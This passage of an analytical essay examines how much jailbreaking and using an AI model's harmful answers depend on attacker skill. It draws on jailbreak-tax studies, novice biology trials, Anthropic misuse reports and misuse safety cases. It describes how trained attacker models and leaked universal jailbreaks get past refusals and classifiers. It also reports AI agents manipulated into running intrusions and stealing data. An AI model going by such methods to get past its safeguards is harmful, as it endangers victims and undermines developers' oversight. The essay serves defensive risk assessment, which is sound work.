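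Specialists can also build an AI attacker for others to use. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey since updated with later work, describes small "investigator" models that researchers train by rewarding them for inputs that produce a chosen behaviour. Some have only about a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, but can jailbreak much larger models. Running a trained investigator takes much less knowledge of machine learning than training one, and a model of that size fits on an ordinary computer.

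Finally, someone has to judge whether the answer is good. Hagendorff and colleagues used three AI models as judges and reserved the top score for guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow. They checked some of the answers by hand, but could not confirm that all of them were accurate or rule out that the models had made things up. An amateur who receives confident instructions from an AI attacker also has to judge whether they are accurate, but with less knowledge and no panel of judges.

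## What an attacker must know after the jailbreak

An amateur with a borrowed jailbreak may get an answer that is wrong, incomplete or too advanced to use. For some harms this hardly matters. The people who got a fake news story out of GPT-3.5 could read it and judge whether it was believable. But someone who wants to break into a company's network or make a virus still has to ask the right questions, notice mistakes in the answers and carry out the work.

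### The steps between an answer and harm

If an attack depends on all of these steps, its chance of success is

P(jailbreak) × P(right questions) × P(usable answers) × P(work succeeds),

where each probability assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. Suppose a novice has a 5 per cent chance of getting through the last three steps together and a specialist has a 50 per cent chance. A better jailbreak that raises the first probability from 20 to 80 per cent raises the novice's overall chance from 1 to 4 per cent and the specialist's from 10 to 40 per cent. The same jailbreak therefore adds ten times as many percentage points for the specialist, although a specialist may also manage without the model.

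A novice may not know which questions matter. Jailbreaks can worsen this problem because they often make the question vaguer, as happened in Anthropic's first bounty, and noticing what the vaguer version leaves out takes some knowledge of the subject.

How easily an attacker can spot errors depends on the field. Faulty code often fails as soon as someone runs it, and the attacker can paste the error message back into the chat. A laboratory experiment can fail after a week and leave the attacker unsure which step went wrong. An attacker without the right background gains little from reading the answer closely, and crowdworkers are poor judges of technical answers for the same reason.

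Finally, the work may need materials, equipment and hands-on skill. An AI agent can carry out much of a computer intrusion, but a person usually has to do laboratory work.

### How much a jailbreak damages the answer

Some jailbreaks make a model's answers worse, possibly because the model has to decode a disguised question or follow a complicated story while it works on the problem. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, define this loss as

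jailbreak tax = (normal accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / normal accuracy,

where the jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions that the model agreed to answer. If a model normally gets 80 per cent of questions right and a jailbroken one gets 60 per cent, the tax is 25 per cent.

Judging whether a bomb design would work takes expertise, so Nikolić and colleagues used questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama models to refuse maths or biology questions, then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems to mention things like bombs, which set off the model's own safeguards. They kept only the problems the model could still solve when equally odd but harmless words, such as unicorns, replaced the dangerous ones. Strange wording alone therefore can't explain the model's wrong answers after the jailbreak.

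All the tested jailbreaks got past the model's refusals to answer maths questions. Some barely reduced its accuracy, while the worst reduced it by 92 per cent. The attacks that reduced accuracy most used a second AI model to keep rewriting the request. Counting only refusals would have made the useful and useless jailbreaks look about equally effective.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones lose less. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's models, using harmless science questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty hunters and professional red teams. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost an average of 33.1 per cent of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 lost an average of only 7.7 per cent at its maximum thinking setting, and at that setting the jailbroken Opus still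 scored higher than an unjailbroken Claude Sonnet 4.5 on all five sets of questions. Larger models lost less partly because they could decode disguised questions that Haiku could not.

An ordinary attacker would probably lose more than this. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues tried ten wordings of the question and kept the highest-scoring one. That is sensible for estimating the worst case, but an attacker without an answer key can't tell which wording produced the most correct answers. No single wording was best for more than a fifth of the jailbreaks.

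The loss also depends on the attacker's jailbreaking skill. The researchers sent 25 harmful biology requests to the three models that Anthropic protects with classifiers. Only one jailbreak, an automated attack, had both a high chance of evading the classifiers (92 to 100 per cent) and a loss of accuracy below 5 per cent. Complicated encodings sometimes evaded them too, but reduced the model's accuracy by about a third, and most of the other jailbreaks rarely got through. An attacker who can build or obtain the automated attack therefore keeps nearly all of the model's accuracy, while others lose more of it or usually fail to evade the classifiers.

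Zhu and colleagues advise developers not to rely on the jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. Their results support that advice for a strong attacker. But they tested only Anthropic's models and assumed that the losses on harmless questions would carry over to harmful ones.

### Small errors in long tasks

The averages for Opus 4.6 imply that it got roughly 92 per cent of the questions right normally and 85 per cent when jailbroken. This difference matters more in a long task, where errors accumulate. If a task has *k* steps, the model gets each one wrong with probability *e*, and the user catches and corrects a share *c* of the errors, the chance of finishing without an uncorrected error is

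(1 − *e*(1 − *c*))^*k*.

The table applies this to a task of ten steps.

| Errors the user catches | Normal model (*e* = 8%) | Jailbroken model (*e* = 15%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 20% |
| Half | 66% | 46% |
| Nine in ten | 92% | 86% |

The jailbreak more than halves the chances of success for someone who catches no errors but barely affects the chances of someone who catches nearly all of them. Subject knowledge can therefore make up for much of the damage a clumsy jailbreak does.

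The formula assumes that errors are independent and that any one error ruins the result. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is also only a rough guide to *e*. Still, Zhu and colleagues found larger losses on questions that needed more reasoning. In a preliminary test on a task where the model had to act as an agent, jailbreaks reduced performance by an average of 40 per cent in a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals.

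### Novices on computer-based biology tasks

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps novices solve biology problems. The 57 participants had little or no experience of complex biological experiments. They worked either with the internet alone or with both the internet and several models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. They had up to 13 hours for the longest task.

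AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to just over 17 per cent, a factor of about three and a half. The paper's figure of 4.16 times more accurate is a ratio of odds.

On three of the four tests with expert results, novices with AI also beat experts who worked without it. On a virology troubleshooting test, for example, the novices scored 28 per cent and the experts 22 per cent. The novices had a time advantage, though, with up to an hour and a half for each of these questions, compared with 15 to 30 minutes for the experts.

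The novices often did worse than the models alone. On a test of molecular biology techniques, a model alone scored 49 per cent, while novices with AI scored 25 per cent. The novices may have asked the wrong questions, or rejected right answers and accepted wrong ones. About 83 per cent of them checked the models' answers at least once, but they still did not judge the answers well. When people with AI said they were 100 per cent confident, their average score was about 45 per cent.

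Participants' notes describe how they checked the models' answers. One participant got only general suggestions until they asked for exact details, and then compared every number with the original database. Another got contradictory answers from Claude and Gemini and had to look elsewhere to settle the question.

### What the novices reported about safeguards

The researchers had an AI model read the notes of participants with AI, and it found no sign in 89.6 per cent of cases that safeguards had made the information difficult to get. This is the study's best-known figure, but it does not mean that 89.6 per cent of these participants reported little difficulty. The suggested topics for the notes did not include safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and switched to another model might never have mentioned it.

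The AI's coding also looks unreliable. It applied the label "LLM refusal" to 25 per cent of people who had AI models and 22 per cent of people who didn't, even though the second group had no model to refuse them. The published percentages fit a group of 77 people with AI, but the whole study had only 57 participants.

The scores are better evidence that safeguards did not stop most of these requests, since accuracy could hardly have tripled if the models had refused to help. But the questions came from biology tests, which look more innocent than a request for a weapon, and participants could choose among several models. When the researchers ran four models without human participants on the longest virology task, two refused most or all of the prompts. The participants were also novices in biology but not all new to jailbreaking, since some had experience writing prompts and the group included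 expert red-teamers.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that a plausible wrong answer may stop a novice more effectively than a refusal, because a novice who is refused knows to try something else. The participants' overconfidence is consistent with this, but the researchers did not compare the two responses in an experiment. Wrong answers would also harm legitimate users who could not spot them.

### A laboratory trial without safety classifiers

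Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices carry out the work. The trial used models without safety classifiers, which removed much of the need to jailbreak them. (Turning off classifiers does not undo a model's training to refuse.)

Between June and August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions in a laboratory in Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI beforehand. The AI group could use Anthropic's Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, Google's Gemini 2.5 models, and several OpenAI models, including o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.5. They could also use GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once these came out in August.

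The participants had five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to use. The core tasks, in order, were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles.

| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
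| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Neither difference is statistically significant, but so few people completed the core sequence that the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. Hong and colleagues had expected success rates of about 40 per cent with AI and 19 per cent without it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

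To get a more precise estimate, the researchers combined all five tasks in one statistical model after seeing the results. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may therefore have made no difference or even reduced the chance of success, but it is unlikely to have made success more than 2.6 times as likely. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, so AI may have helped people get further without helping many of them finish.

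The DNA task shows how a lack of subject knowledge can hold people back. The models often produced incorrect sequences and recommended the wrong materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than those without it, but were about as likely to ask for the right ones. Hong and colleagues think novices may not have recognised wrong answers or known what to ask next.

Using AI more did not predict success at growing cells, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that watching someone do laboratory work may teach more than reading about it. But more than half the people without AI learned to grow cells, far more than the researchers had expected, so some practical skills are easier to pick up than specialists assume.

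The trial can't show how much a trained biologist would gain from AI, because it excluded anyone with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. About half of the participants studied biological subjects, so the group was not typical of the public.

AI seems to have helped much less in the laboratory than on Zhang and colleagues' computer-based tasks, although the two studies used many of the same models. The participants and tasks differed, so the gap is only a rough measure of how hard the practical work is. Hong and colleagues left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, steps that would make a real attempt harder. But they warn against treating their result as a worst case, since models and people's ability to use them are improving. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

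### Low-skilled people in real cases

Developers' reports on banned accounts describe people who used AI to make up for knowledge they lacked. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Report Shows Bad Actors Abusing Claude in Attacks* (2025), the seller charged $400 to $1,200 and appeared to depend on AI to develop the software.

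This is a good example of AI replacing subject knowledge, but in a field where mistakes are relatively easy to find. A ransomware developer can test each version on a spare computer and ask the model to fix whatever fails. The case doesn't show that the same person could have done dangerous laboratory work.

The same Anthropic report describes North Korean workers who got jobs at technology companies by fraud. Anthropic concluded that they "cannot otherwise write basic code or communicate professionally in English", yet they passed technical interviews and kept their jobs. They needed less subject knowledge than before. They may not have needed a jailbreak, since a request for help with a programming task looks the same whoever sends it.

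Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious computer activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. About two-thirds of the accounts used AI to write malicious software or do similar work to prepare attacks, but only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network they had already broken into.

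A model can supply a long list of techniques to anyone, so the number of techniques is a weaker measure of a person's skill than it used to be. The two groups may therefore have differed in capability despite their similar counts. Anthropic concludes that "orchestration", rather than technical skill, now separates low-risk from high-risk attackers. The more dangerous ones set up systems in which AI carries out one stage of an attack after another. But designing such a system also takes skill, at least until someone packages it for others to use.

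### State-linked groups and organised criminals

In November 2025 Anthropic disrupted a state-sponsored espionage campaign in which an attacker manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, into attempting to break into targets around the world with little human help. ITPro's *These sorts of post-compromise techniques used to be restricted to actors* reports that the attacker used 30 techniques, about the same number as many medium-risk accounts, but got the maximum score of 100 on Anthropic's risk scale. The ability to automate the work made this attacker dangerous.

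Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group linked to the Russian state used AI to run phishing campaigns and keep access to computers it had broken into. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, including ministries and embassies, according to Hindustan Times' *Phishing, weapons and spying*. In another, someone based in China used Claude for work on an anti-torpedo system intended for the Chinese navy. People who develop naval weapons presumably already know the field, so this case is better evidence that AI speeds up specialists than that it replaces them.

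Criminals with no known link to a state have operated at a similar scale. In one attack on a software provider, they took data belonging to about 200 of its customers in around 34 hours, and AI agents did nearly all the work. In several such cases, people mainly chose the targets and reviewed the stolen data, which still takes judgement about what is worth stealing but much less technical work.

CyberScoop summarises the report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state-sponsored hackers once had over lone criminals. Some of the examples are weaker evidence for this than they seem. In one case, Chinese undergraduates ran an operation to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws), but students can be very good hackers, so they may not have been novices.

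The Indian Express' *Russian espionage, dissident monitoring and AI cyberattacks* concludes more cautiously from the report that a sophisticated attack may no longer indicate much about the attacker's skill. This also makes it harder for developers to judge a user's skill from account activity.

### Why detected cases are a biased sample

Anthropic can report only the misuse it notices, and it probably notices careless people more often. Suppose skilled and unskilled attackers are equally common, but the company detects 10 per cent of the skilled ones and 50 per cent of the unskilled. Skilled attackers would then make up 17 per cent of detected cases. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, points out that sophisticated attackers may also choose open models or other companies' models to avoid Anthropic's monitoring.

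The company's choice of cases can bias the evidence in the opposite direction. Anthropic says the cases in its 2026 report "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it found. The study of 832 accounts included only those with enough detail for a thorough assessment, so it may over-represent heavy Claude users. Between the first and second halves of that study, the share of accounts Anthropic rated medium risk or higher rose from 33 to 56 per cent. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but changes in detection or in which accounts had enough detail could have contributed.

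A ban also doesn't prove that someone jailbroke a model. Anthropic can close an account because of what its owner was trying to do, even if every request looked harmless by itself or the model refused the worst ones. The only misuse of Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable and Mythos, in the 2026 report was one case of copying a model's abilities into another model. Their safeguards may have discouraged attackers, but the models were also new, and Anthropic may have missed some successful attacks.

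## What this means for threat models that assume sophisticated attackers

A threat model that assumes only sophisticated attackers can misuse an AI model may rest on any of three claims: that getting past the safeguards takes sophistication, that using the answers does, or that nobody else will try. The assumption holds for a given harm if any one of these claims is true. For example, someone who can't use an answer does little harm with it, even if it was easy to get.

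One barrier can also disappear while the others stay in place. A leaked jailbreak gets amateurs past the safeguards even if they know no biology, and a more capable model with equally strong safeguards gives them clearer help.

### Getting past the safeguards

Jailbreaking most models takes little sophistication. Anthropic wrote in its February 2026 Risk Report that many effective universal jailbreaks are publicly known and get around the refusal training of most current models. Classifiers like the ones Anthropic uses are much harder to beat. Experts have needed hours to weeks to do it, though someone who copies their method needs far less time and skill.

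Some people can use a model without facing its safeguards. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026 Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. Outside vendors had vetted the about 50,000 people with access, but Anthropic admitted that many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable of the two kinds of attacker it plans for. An article on Webull, apparently about the same lapse, adds that Anthropic fixed the problem and found no evidence of misuse.

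Anthropic also exempts some customers from the classifiers, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. It pays specialist firms to search the dark web for stolen API keys (codes that let software use a model through a customer's account), especially those from exempt organisations. An attacker with one of those keys might not need a jailbreak. Open models are another gap, since Davies sees much less progress in protecting models whose internal numbers an attacker can change directly.

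### Using the answers

The claim that using the answers takes sophistication is strongest for laboratory work and weakest for text and code, where an amateur can often tell whether the result works. The February report gives some direct evidence on biological weapons. Participants in a trial had two days to plan how to acquire a weapon, and graders scored the plans. People using Claude Opus 4 without safeguards averaged 63 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for people with only the internet, but every participant made critical errors.

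The trial suggests that a jailbroken Opus 4 would have improved an amateur's plan without making it workable. Anthropic did not repeat the trial with Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time of the report, so the result may be out of date.

By August 2026, according to the article on Webull, Anthropic was acting as though its models could significantly help relevant attackers obtain or use chemical or biological weapons. The company did not say that its models could replace the rare experts needed to develop new kinds. Its approach was a precaution and does not show that the models had crossed that threshold. But it means that Anthropic no longer relies on amateurs' lack of knowledge to stop them from obtaining or using known weapons.

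### Who tries

Unsophisticated people clearly do attempt computer crime. Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes a political activist with stolen API keys, several unconnected criminals and a state espionage operator. Each kept up attacks on multiple victims, and Anthropic thinks these attacks would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. Anyone can now download software that automates much of this work.

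One of the criminals searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys, but left his own server's address and several of his access codes exposed. He was both productive and careless, so it's hard to call him either sophisticated or unsophisticated.

The cases in biology suggest the opposite. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* describes attempts by researchers to use Claude for work that could aid weapons development. Anthropic presented five such cases. If they are typical, the people to worry about in biology already have training, and AI may save them time rather than teach them the basics. But Anthropic picked notable cases, and it would probably not have included a novice who asked a few clumsy questions and was refused.

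So all three claims don't hold for much of the computer crime committed with the help of weakly protected models. For biological weapons, the practical work still seems to stop most amateurs, but developers have less reason to count on that with each new model.

### The attackers in Anthropic's policy

Safety policies do not always assume sophisticated attackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, names different attackers for different capabilities. The table summarises the version in force since July 2026.

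| What the model can do | Attackers a developer should guard against |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and relatively small teams |
| Replace the rare specialists needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Well-resourced teams, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities |
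| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | Any user, including teams backed by leading states, and malicious employees |

These recommendations are for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them all on its own. For known weapons, it makes a firmer promise to keep protections at least as strong as they are now.

The policy gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of a basic technical background. Anthropic has described the corresponding safeguards as mainly a defence against people with "relatively modest resources and expertise". So for known weapons, the policy assumes an unsophisticated attacker. But a degree measures subject knowledge, and the policy doesn't specify the attacker's jailbreaking skill.

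In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders, such as employees working for a foreign state, from the security standard that then applied to its most capable models. It reasoned that the main biological threat came from large numbers of people getting unguarded access, and that a universal jailbreak was more likely than theft of the model to give them that access. Insiders now appear only in the policy's recommendations for models that can automate research.

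According to Anthropic's February report, making a biological weapon takes months, so a non-expert would probably need dozens of answers over weeks or longer. The company therefore worries most about jailbreaks that work on many questions and do not make the answers worse. An attacker whose jailbreak worked only once, or introduced errors into the model's chemistry, would be unable to continue.

This reasoning makes sense for someone who needs continual help, but less so for someone who gets a complete plan in one sitting and then follows it without the model. Anthropic considers the second case less likely, but acknowledges that it has less confidence in its safeguards if short conversations are enough. It is also uncertain how skilled real attackers are.

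For computer attacks, Anthropic's draft scale of jailbreak severity gives the top mark for capability gain when the output is as good as a domain expert's or significantly speeds up experts. A jailbreak that offers no gain over existing tools gets the lowest overall rating, no matter how public or easy to use it is.

The scale could understate the risk from amateurs. A jailbreak might let 10,000 beginners do what an expert can already do with free tools, which may help the beginners a lot even if it doesn't help the expert. Reviewers can correct for this by raising the final rating if they think the scale has missed something.

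### From expert hours to a novice's chances

If a policy is about people with basic backgrounds but the red teamers are experts, someone has to use the experts' results to estimate how well people with basic backgrounds would do. Developers can do this in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes safety cases that rely on a model being incapable of serious harm from those that rely on safeguards. Only the second kind requires an estimate of how hard the safeguards are to break.

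The most detailed public example is *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere. It describes a hypothetical developer who wants to show that an AI assistant adds less than a set amount of risk. It defines a novice as someone with little or no experience in the harmful field and less than $30,000 to spend.

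The developer goes through these steps:

1. Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask.
2. Red teamers try to get the requests answered. The developer records how many answers each person has obtained after each hour, and grades each answer from 0 (useless) to 1 (as helpful as an unguarded model's).
3. The developer adds time for account bans. Red teamers keep their accounts during the main test, but the software tells them when they would have lost one. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks.
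4. The developer combines everyone's results into a curve that gives the time needed to get any number of answers.
5. A model of risk combines this curve with estimates of how many people will try, how long they will persist and how likely they are to succeed.

The calculation in the last step assumes that safeguards only cost the attacker time. Suppose a novice needs *r* answers and would ask for *Q* a day from an unguarded model, which takes *r*/*Q* days. If evading the safeguards for *r* answers takes an extra *E*(*r*) days, then

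*p*(guarded, after *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days) = *p*(unguarded, after *r*/*Q* days),

where *p* is the novice's chance of having succeeded. In other words, the novice makes the same progress but gets there later, and some people give up before then.

In an invented example, a novice needs 60 answers and gets two a day from an unguarded model, so the work takes 30 days. Of those who start, 40 per cent would last 30 days, and 5 per cent of those would succeed, so each attempt has a 2 per cent chance of success. Now suppose the red team's results imply that evading the safeguards would add 60 days. If only 10 per cent of people would last 90 days, and 5 per cent of those would still succeed, the chance per attempt falls to 0.5 per cent. With ten attempts a year, the developer would expect one success every 20 years instead of one every five.

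A universal jailbreak removes most of this benefit. If it takes three days to find and then works on every request, the novice needs 33 days instead of 90, and hardly anyone gives up because of the three extra days.

### The step that needs novice data

The argument depends on red teamers being better than the people they stand in for. Clymer and colleagues separately claim that the average red teamer is more competent than the average novice, with comparable resources and good reasons to try hard. If that's true, a novice would take longer than the red team, so the red team's hours are a cautious estimate of a novice's.

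Clymer and colleagues support the claim that the red team is "more competent than novices" only with evidence about the red team. The developer hires contractors with a record of evading safeguards, pays them well for success, makes sure they own no shares in the company, and gives them at least as much information as an attacker would have. It's reasonable to expect people hired for their skill to outperform novices, but the evidence includes no test of novices for comparison.

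The definition of a novice makes the gap worse, because it excludes people with experience in the harmful field but not people with experience in jailbreaking. Someone who jailbreaks models every weekend but has never studied biology counts as a novice, and could easily be faster than a hired contractor.

An average can also hide the most skilled attackers, who matter most. If jailbreaking skill among novices follows a bell curve and the average red teamer is two standard deviations above the average novice, about 2.3 per cent of novices would be better than the average red teamer. If ten novices try in a year, there is a 21 per cent chance that at least one of them is that skilled. Among 10,000 novices, about 230 would be. The developer could partly allow for this by using the fastest red teamers' times instead of the average.

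Clymer and colleagues also have the developer drop contractors who do much worse than the rest, to keep the others motivated. Dropping them makes the estimate more cautious, but they are probably the contractors most like ordinary attackers.

The safety case requires only that the red team be no worse, which a test with a few dozen novices could check. The size of the difference matters only to a developer who wants a realistic estimate of risk instead of an upper limit. Clymer and colleagues also warn against too much caution, since safety tests that keep "crying wolf" burden companies unnecessarily.

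### When a method leaks

Copying is a more serious problem for the argument than a talented novice, because it lets an attacker work quickly without skill. Clymer and colleagues address this by continuing the tests after release. Their red team can search social media and buy jailbreaks on black markets, as an attacker could. The developer also buys jailbreaks that are cheap enough for a novice, and retrains its defences every 24 hours on the ones it finds.

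They also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards stop working. With their example values, risk takes three months to rise above the developer's limit, so a developer that can fix the problem or restrict access within a month would act in time.

The three months are possible mostly because someone who gets the jailbreak today still needs months of work to cause harm. Computer intrusion gives a developer no such delay. In one case in Anthropic's September report, an attacker went from a single stolen access code to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. Clymer and colleagues say their approach is hard to apply to harms that happen quickly or need only a few answers from the model, and they leave the problem open.

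The simulation also assumes that the leak does not change how many people try or when they start. A widely shared jailbreak could well attract people who would never have looked for one.

### Ten thousand amateurs and twenty experts

A threat model that ignores amateurs because each one almost always fails can miss more than half of the successful jailbreaks. Suppose 10,000 amateurs each have a 0.1 per cent chance of jailbreaking a model in one attempt, and 20 experts each have a 40 per cent chance. The expected number of successes is 10,000 × 0.001 = 10 for the amateurs and 20 × 0.4 = 8 for the experts.

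The table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

| Assumptions | Amateurs who succeed | Experts who succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt each | 10 | 8 |
| Ten attempts each | 100 | 20 |
| Ten attempts each, but only 50 of the amateurs have any chance | 45 | 20 |
| Up to ten attempts each, with half of all attempts leading to an immediate ban | 20 | 11 |
| One attempt each, after a leaked method reaches 5% of the amateurs | 260 | 8 |

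Extra attempts help the amateurs more, because most experts would succeed within a few attempts anyway. The tenfold increase assumes that all the amateurs are equally able. If 50 of them have a 20 per cent chance per attempt and the rest have none, one attempt each still gives 10 successes, but ten attempts each give only 45.

Bans also affect the amateurs more, cutting their successes by four-fifths and the experts' by a little under half, since an expert often succeeds before setting off an alarm. These figures assume that nobody gets another account. In Anthropic's September report, criminals used one stolen API key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a developer can't count on that. The February report says that Anthropic has put less effort into analysing conversations after the fact, because it did not find the results useful enough to act on.

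The leak has by far the largest effect. It reaches 500 amateurs and works for half of them, which adds 250 successes to the roughly 10 from everyone else. Even if it reached only 20 people, it would produce as many successes as all 10,000 amateurs would achieve without it. If each expert who succeeds has a 10 per cent chance of publishing the method, there is a 56 per cent chance that at least one of the 20 experts will. So in this example, the harm experts might do themselves is a smaller risk than the chance that they publish a method others can use.

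The number of people who try is just as important and much harder to know. If there are 100 amateurs instead of 10,000, every figure in the amateurs' column is divided by 100, and the experts' figure is larger in every row. An estimate of 100 may be closer to the truth for biological weapons, while 10,000 could be far too low for fraud.

A successful jailbreak leads to a harmful act only if someone can use the answers. If 5 per cent of the amateurs who succeed can do so, the 10 successes in the first row would lead to 0.5 harmful acts, and the 260 in the last row to 13. Without subject knowledge, the 20 experts would commit only about 0.4 harmful acts. If each worked with a specialist who had a 50 per cent chance of using the answers, they would commit four, eight times as many as the amateurs in the first row.

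A developer that can measure only one of these quantities should probably measure how far and how fast a working method spreads. The second priority would be how many amateurs can use it once they have it.

### Whom to recruit

The main reason to recruit experts is efficiency. If 8 of 20 experts break a safeguard, the developer knows it can be broken and has eight methods to defend against. The true success rate for similar experts is probably between about 19 and 64 per cent, which is imprecise but still shows that the safeguard is weak.

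Twenty amateurs with a 0.1 per cent chance each would almost certainly find nothing. To show with 95 per cent confidence that amateurs succeed less than 0.1 per cent of the time, a developer would need about 3,000 of them to try and all to fail. At 11 hours each, the average in Anthropic's public demonstration, that would take 33,000 hours. Even then, the result would allow for up to ten successes among 10,000 people.

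Under its policy, Anthropic aims to make its internal red team better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounties combined. This is an ambitious goal, because those bounties have averaged more than 100 active participants a month since May 2025, according to the February report. Meeting it would improve the search for the worst case, but the company would learn nothing more about ordinary users, who would resemble the testers even less than they do now.

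One argument for recruiting a broader crowd is that experts tend to know the same techniques. Clymer and colleagues recommend a varied red team for this reason, and suggest attracting one through a bug bounty. Novices in Yu and colleagues' study found an approach missing from hundreds of published jailbreaks. CAISI values public competitions because participants keep inventing attacks, whereas a fixed set of test prompts becomes outdated.

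Open competitions mostly attract enthusiasts, so a developer that wants to know what ordinary users can do has to recruit them deliberately, pay them for their time whether or not they succeed, and record how experienced they are before they start.

To learn about amateurs without waiting for 3,000 of them to fail, a developer could give 100 novices a working jailbreak and harmless test questions that the safeguards treat as forbidden. If about half got answers, the true share of novices who can use the jailbreak would probably be between 40 and 60 per cent. The test would measure one of the quantities that mattered most in the calculation, and it would also show whether novices can repair a jailbreak after a small change to the safeguards.

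A developer could also compare novices and experts on a target of medium difficulty, then use the skill-difficulty model to estimate the novices' chances on a harder one. Suppose 80 per cent of experts and 20 per cent of novices break the medium target. The experts' odds of success are 4 to 1 and the novices' are 1 to 4, a ratio of 16. If 10 per cent of experts break the harder target and the ratio stays the same, about 0.7 per cent of novices would break it. A few dozen people in each group would be enough for a rough estimate. The weak point is the assumption that the ratio stays the same. It has held up fairly well for AI attackers, but nobody seems to have tested it on people.

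### What a developer can claim

Each kind of test supports a different claim, so a developer can easily overstate a result by presenting it as if it came from another kind of test.

| Test | What it shows if people succeed | What it shows if nobody succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with plenty of time | People with this skill can break the safeguard in about this many hours | Amateurs working alone would probably fail too |
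| A large group of ordinary users | Roughly what share of similar users would succeed | The share is probably below 3 divided by the number of people tested |
| Novices with a working jailbreak | How much a leak would help amateurs | This method is hard to pass on, though another might not be |
| Attempts to get around bans | How much time a ban costs an attacker | Bans hold against people who stay within the law |

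If experts needed 40 hours to jailbreak a model, that is how long they took to discover a jailbreak, and an attacker would not necessarily need that long. People testing account bans cannot legally buy stolen accounts, so Clymer and colleagues have experts estimate how much buying them would help a criminal.

These tests can't measure how many people will try to cause harm. That number has to come from police records, intelligence and developers' own monitoring, and it affects the estimate of risk as much as the success rate does. The results also go out of date once someone publishes a better jailbreaking method, which is why the hypothetical developer in Clymer and colleagues' paper tests continuously.
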